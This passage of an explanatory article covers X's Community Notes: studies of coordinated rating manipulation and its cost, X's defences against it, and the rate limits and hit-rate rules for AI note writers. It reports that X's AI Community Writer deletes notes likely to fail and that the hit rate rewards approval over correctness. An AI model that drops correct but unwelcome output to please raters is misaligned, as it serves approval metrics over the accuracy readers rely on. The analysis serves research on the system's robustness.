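Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that a group gets a poor note shown. Using real notes and simulated votes, they estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings would be enough to lift a note over the threshold for up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores. None of the notes already scored as Not Helpful could be lifted with so few ratings. The algorithm is vulnerable because it infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, which people choose for themselves, so a group can look more diverse than it is.

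This estimate covers only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and X has added another defence as a result of the study. It asks some contributors to rate a note, calculates a second score from their ratings, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. A group can't choose whom X asks, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the group would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

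Notes can also disappear without any conspiracy. Chuai and colleagues found that 13,202 of the 43,782 notes displayed in their data, or 30.2%, later lost their Helpful status. Many ratings arrived once a note was displayed, with people who shared the author's views becoming more favourable and people with opposing views more hostile. Some of those ratings may have been strategic, but an honest reader who disagrees with a note would rate it the same way. X locks a note's status after two weeks, which limits how long new ratings can change it.

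### AI writers that may not rate

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rated them. X opened the programme to AI writers on those terms in September 2025. The division seems sensible, since anyone who could run AI raters could make them appear to hold as many different viewpoints as the formula required.

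An AI writer first submits 50 notes that nobody rates. At least 95% must have working links, and software must classify at least 98% as free of harassment or abuse. Another program scores each note on how likely people are to find it helpful. At least 30% must score higher than the bottom fifth of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score as low as the bottom twentieth.

This test excludes few applicants. Of the 65 accounts that began it, 52 submitted all 50 notes, and only five of those failed the quality check. The limits afterwards are stricter, because they depend on how people rate the writer's notes:

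hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes counted

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

A new writer may submit ten notes a day. The limit is two for a writer who had eight of their last ten decided notes rated Not Helpful. Human writers have a hit rate of about 1.4% on notes with enough ratings, so the same formula would allow the average human writer five notes a day.

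X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, follows these rules too. In June 2026 it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Miller and colleagues, who built it, report that the daily number of Helpful notes has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. Part of this rise may come from another feature, in which X's language model Grok has, since February 2026, drafted notes that contributors then refine (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

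In an independent field test, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found that 13.1% of their AI writer's notes became Helpful, against 18.0% of human notes, and that the successful ones took a median of 7.4 hours, against 5.9 for human notes. Only 1.1% of the AI notes became Not Helpful, against 4.1% of human notes. They attribute part of the difference to late submission, which left the AI notes with fewer ratings. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer, a different program, was first on 60% of the posts in June 2026 where it and someone else both wrote a note that survived.

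AI writers can't vote, but they influence what people vote on. The hit rate rewards notes that raters will approve, so a writer gains little by proposing a correct note that one side will reject. In the largest feed of candidate posts, the Community Writer's first filter discarded about a quarter of the posts on which human notes had become Helpful. The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when they seem likely to fail, sometimes after three ratings. This saves volunteers time, but it may remove a correct, unwelcome note before the people who would have supported it see it.

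### What the entry rules and the scoring rule each contribute

The scoring rule stops a large one-sided group from outvoting everybody else, and entry rules add little protection. Truong and colleagues repeated their simulations of targeted suppression without the filter that removes raters with poor records, and the results hardly changed. The filter caught most dishonest raters when they were rare, but they did little harm then anyway. When they were numerous, they shifted the consensus that the filter used to judge everybody. Many of the raters it removed in the targeted simulations were honest.

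The phone requirement makes manipulation more expensive, but not by much. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of pushing a single vulnerable note past the core formula at about $30, nearly all of it for eligible accounts. Stricter identity checks would raise that figure and would also exclude honest people. Making contributors earn the right to write notes spares raters from reading bad ones, but it delays people who have something specific to contribute. A scientist who sees a false post about her own research can't write a note on it until she has helped to judge other people's.

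Because notes need broad agreement to be published, most never appear. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published 8.3% of the notes submitted from 2021 to early 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then most people who were going to see the post had seen it. They also cite an investigation in which 74% of misleading posts for which accurate notes had been written never displayed them.

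Much of this loss comes from a shortage of ratings. A note effectively needs ten to become Helpful, and in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer. The simulations point the same way. When everyone rated every note and nobody cheated, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of the deserving ones. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it suppressed 30% to 40% even under fairly favourable conditions. (The two simulations differed in other ways too, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole gap.)

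Attention from raters therefore helps a note nearly as much as extra votes would. When X notifies contributors about notes to rate, it gives priority to notes by "top writers". These writers need a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones, which only 3.5% of active human writers have. Like reports from trusted flaggers in EU law, their notes are considered sooner but get no extra weight. A newcomer's note, however, may not be considered at all. X could reserve some of its notifications for neglected notes by unknown writers. It already uses the ratings it requests as a check on manipulation, so these requests would make the system both faster and harder to capture, as long as volunteers keep answering them.
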